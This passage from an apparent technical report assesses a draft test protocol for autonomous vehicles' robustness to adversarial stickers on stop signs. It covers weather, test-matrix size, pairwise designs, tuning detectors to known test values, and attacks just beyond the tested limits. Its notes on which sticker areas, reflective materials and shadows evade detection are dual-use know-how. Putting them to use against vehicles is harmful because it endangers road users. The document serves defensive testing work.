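| Normal sign partly behind a tree, rain and cloud at 100%, fog 57%, low sun | 0.70 | About 8 m |

All four scenes failed, but the most extreme weather did not produce the lowest score. The normal sign behind the tree scored higher in heavy rain and fog than the altered sign did in clear weather. At the stopping distance, the glare did not change the altered sign's score, but fog and low sun reduced it almost to zero. A laboratory that set every weather parameter to its maximum could therefore miss a more dangerous combination.

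These results do not show how much the altered sign contributed in the fog. None of the case studies shows a normal sign under the same conditions, so the fog and low light might account for nearly the whole drop. The glare scene is also doubtful because its settings put the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which the researchers treat as night elsewhere. A laboratory should test the normal sign and the altered sign, each in both clear and bad weather.

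The real-world tests were much smaller. Vassilev and colleagues describe two drives, at 10 and 25 mph, towards a normal stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m from the sign, then recovered. At 25 mph, confidence was still zero at the stopping distance. These drives confirm that a real camera can produce late or unstable detections, but not the simulated results for altered signs.

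Rain also means the car has to detect the sign earlier. The study bases the braking distance on the friction between tyres and road. At 50 km/h with a one-second reaction time, the car needs 27 m to stop on dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.75) and 54 m on wet asphalt (0.25). If the camera can first find the sign at 60 m and records 30 frames per second, the car has 71 frames to detect it on the dry road but only 13 on the wet one.

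A sticker that hides the sign only between 60 and 50 m would be harmless on the dry road, but on the wet road the car could no longer stop in time. The draft covers only dry roads, so it needs a second version for wet ones. That version could require the car to approach more slowly in rain.

### The size of the test matrix

Testing each of the draft's six parameters at three levels, such as 120, 240 and 480 cm² for sticker area, gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. With 59 passes per combination, the laboratory would have to make 43,011 passes. At three minutes per pass, each combination would take an afternoon, so testing all of them would take two years of daily work.

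Even a very good vehicle would probably fail such a programme. If the attacks succeeded on only one run in 10,000, the vehicle would have about a 1 per cent chance of completing all 43,011 runs without an error. The more combinations a laboratory tests, the more it needs to set a rule in advance for handling a single failure.

Vassilev and colleagues found that the number of combinations grew in the same way in simulation. Combining five weather parameters, each at three levels, with four kinds of obstruction gave them 972 scenarios, and their second set had 1,056. They concluded that testing every combination becomes unmanageable as the number of parameters grows, and suggested random sampling or a search that concentrates on sensitive areas.

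| Method | Combinations on the road | Passes | Driving time | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 729 | 43,011 | 2,151 hours | Values between the levels |
| Pairwise design | 18 | 1,062 | 53 hours | At least a third of the three-way combinations |
| Simulation, then the six worst cases on the road | 6 | 354 | 18 hours | Dangerous cases that the simulator ranks too low |
| A new random combination for every pass | Up to 59 | 59 | 3 hours | Rare but dangerous combinations |

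A pairwise design includes every pair of levels for any two parameters. For example, it tests the largest sticker area at each speed and at each ambient light level, but not at every combination of speed and light. A standard design covers all the pairs for six parameters in 18 tests. There are 540 three-way combinations of levels, and each test covers 20, so 18 tests cover at most 360. A failure that needs a certain sticker area, dim light and a turned sign together could therefore go unnoticed.

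Simulation can cover all 729 combinations, but the laboratory has to trust the simulator's ranking of them. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, and it simplifies the weather and leaves out the motion blur that real cameras produce at higher speeds. For the draft, the laboratory would also have to add the camera's measured response to infrared light. As in the Volkswagen experiments, the worst cases on the road may not be those that looked worst beforehand, so a few physical tests may confirm the simulator's worst cases but miss others.

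Testing random combinations measures the average success rate, but an attacker can choose the most effective combination. If the attack always works in 7 of the 729 combinations and never in the others, 59 random passes have a 57 per cent chance of missing all seven.

A laboratory could use the methods together by first simulating all 729 combinations. It would then drive each of the 18 pairwise combinations three times to check the simulator's ranking. Finally, it would drive 59 new passes of each of the four combinations that looked worst in either test. The driving takes 290 passes, or about 15 hours. Three passes per combination will reveal an attack that nearly always works but may miss one that works a tenth of the time.

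### Tuning to the listed values

A manufacturer that knows the laboratory's three sticker areas can train its detector on signs with stickers of exactly those areas. Training on attacked signs is legitimate, but the improvement may not extend to other sticker areas. Berghoff and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with random rotation and brightness changes, but without stickers. The classifiers were robust to rotation and brightness changes on at least 93.9 per cent of images, but their robustness to stickers was very low. The researchers attributed such differences at least partly to what the training covered.

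Publishing the ranges but not the exact test values would make it harder to tune a vehicle to the test. The laboratory could use the draft's limits for half its combinations and draw the rest at random shortly before the test, for example 310 cm² in three pieces on a sign turned by 22 degrees. It would also design new patterns. If the vehicle passes at the limits but fails at easier random values, tuning is a likely cause. The laboratory should archive the values and patterns so that another laboratory can repeat the test.

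The audit's Requirement 30, that training and test data be independent, also helps. Alagarswamy and colleagues explain that images from a video of one scene should not appear in both sets. By the same rule, a manufacturer that trained its detector on recordings from the laboratory's track should take the test at another site. In the trial audit, the source code showed that the datasets were separate. A vehicle laboratory would need records of where the manufacturer collected its images.

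### Attacks just outside a bound

A vehicle that withstands 480 cm² of stickers but fails every time at 490 cm² would pass the draft requirement, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. An extra test at 600 cm², a quarter above the limit, could allow at most two failures in 20 passes, which would rule out an attack success rate of 30 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. The requirement would still have an outer limit, at 600 cm², but a vehicle whose performance collapses just above 480 cm² would no longer pass. The legibility condition would apply to the larger stickers too.

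An attack can also fall outside the tests by changing something that the draft does not measure. The draft limits the ambient light but does not require the laboratory to check whether the light falls evenly on the sign. In digital tests by Berghoff and colleagues, the classifiers performed well when the whole image became brighter or darker, but much less well when some parts became brighter and others darker. An attacker could create a similar effect with a shadow, and Gupta and Passerone's survey includes a study of shadows on road signs. The laboratory should therefore measure the light at five points on the sign and add some passes with part of the sign in shadow.

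Another gap in the draft is the material of the stickers. A retroreflective patch of 480 cm² is within the area limit, but a laboratory that uses only matt film would not find out whether the vehicle withstands it. The draft has to either restrict the stickers to matt film and cover retroreflective patches in a separate clause, or add the coefficient of retroreflection and the state of the headlamps to the table. Adding the coefficient alone, at three levels, would triple the full matrix to 2,187 combinations, but the pairwise design could include it without exceeding 18 combinations.
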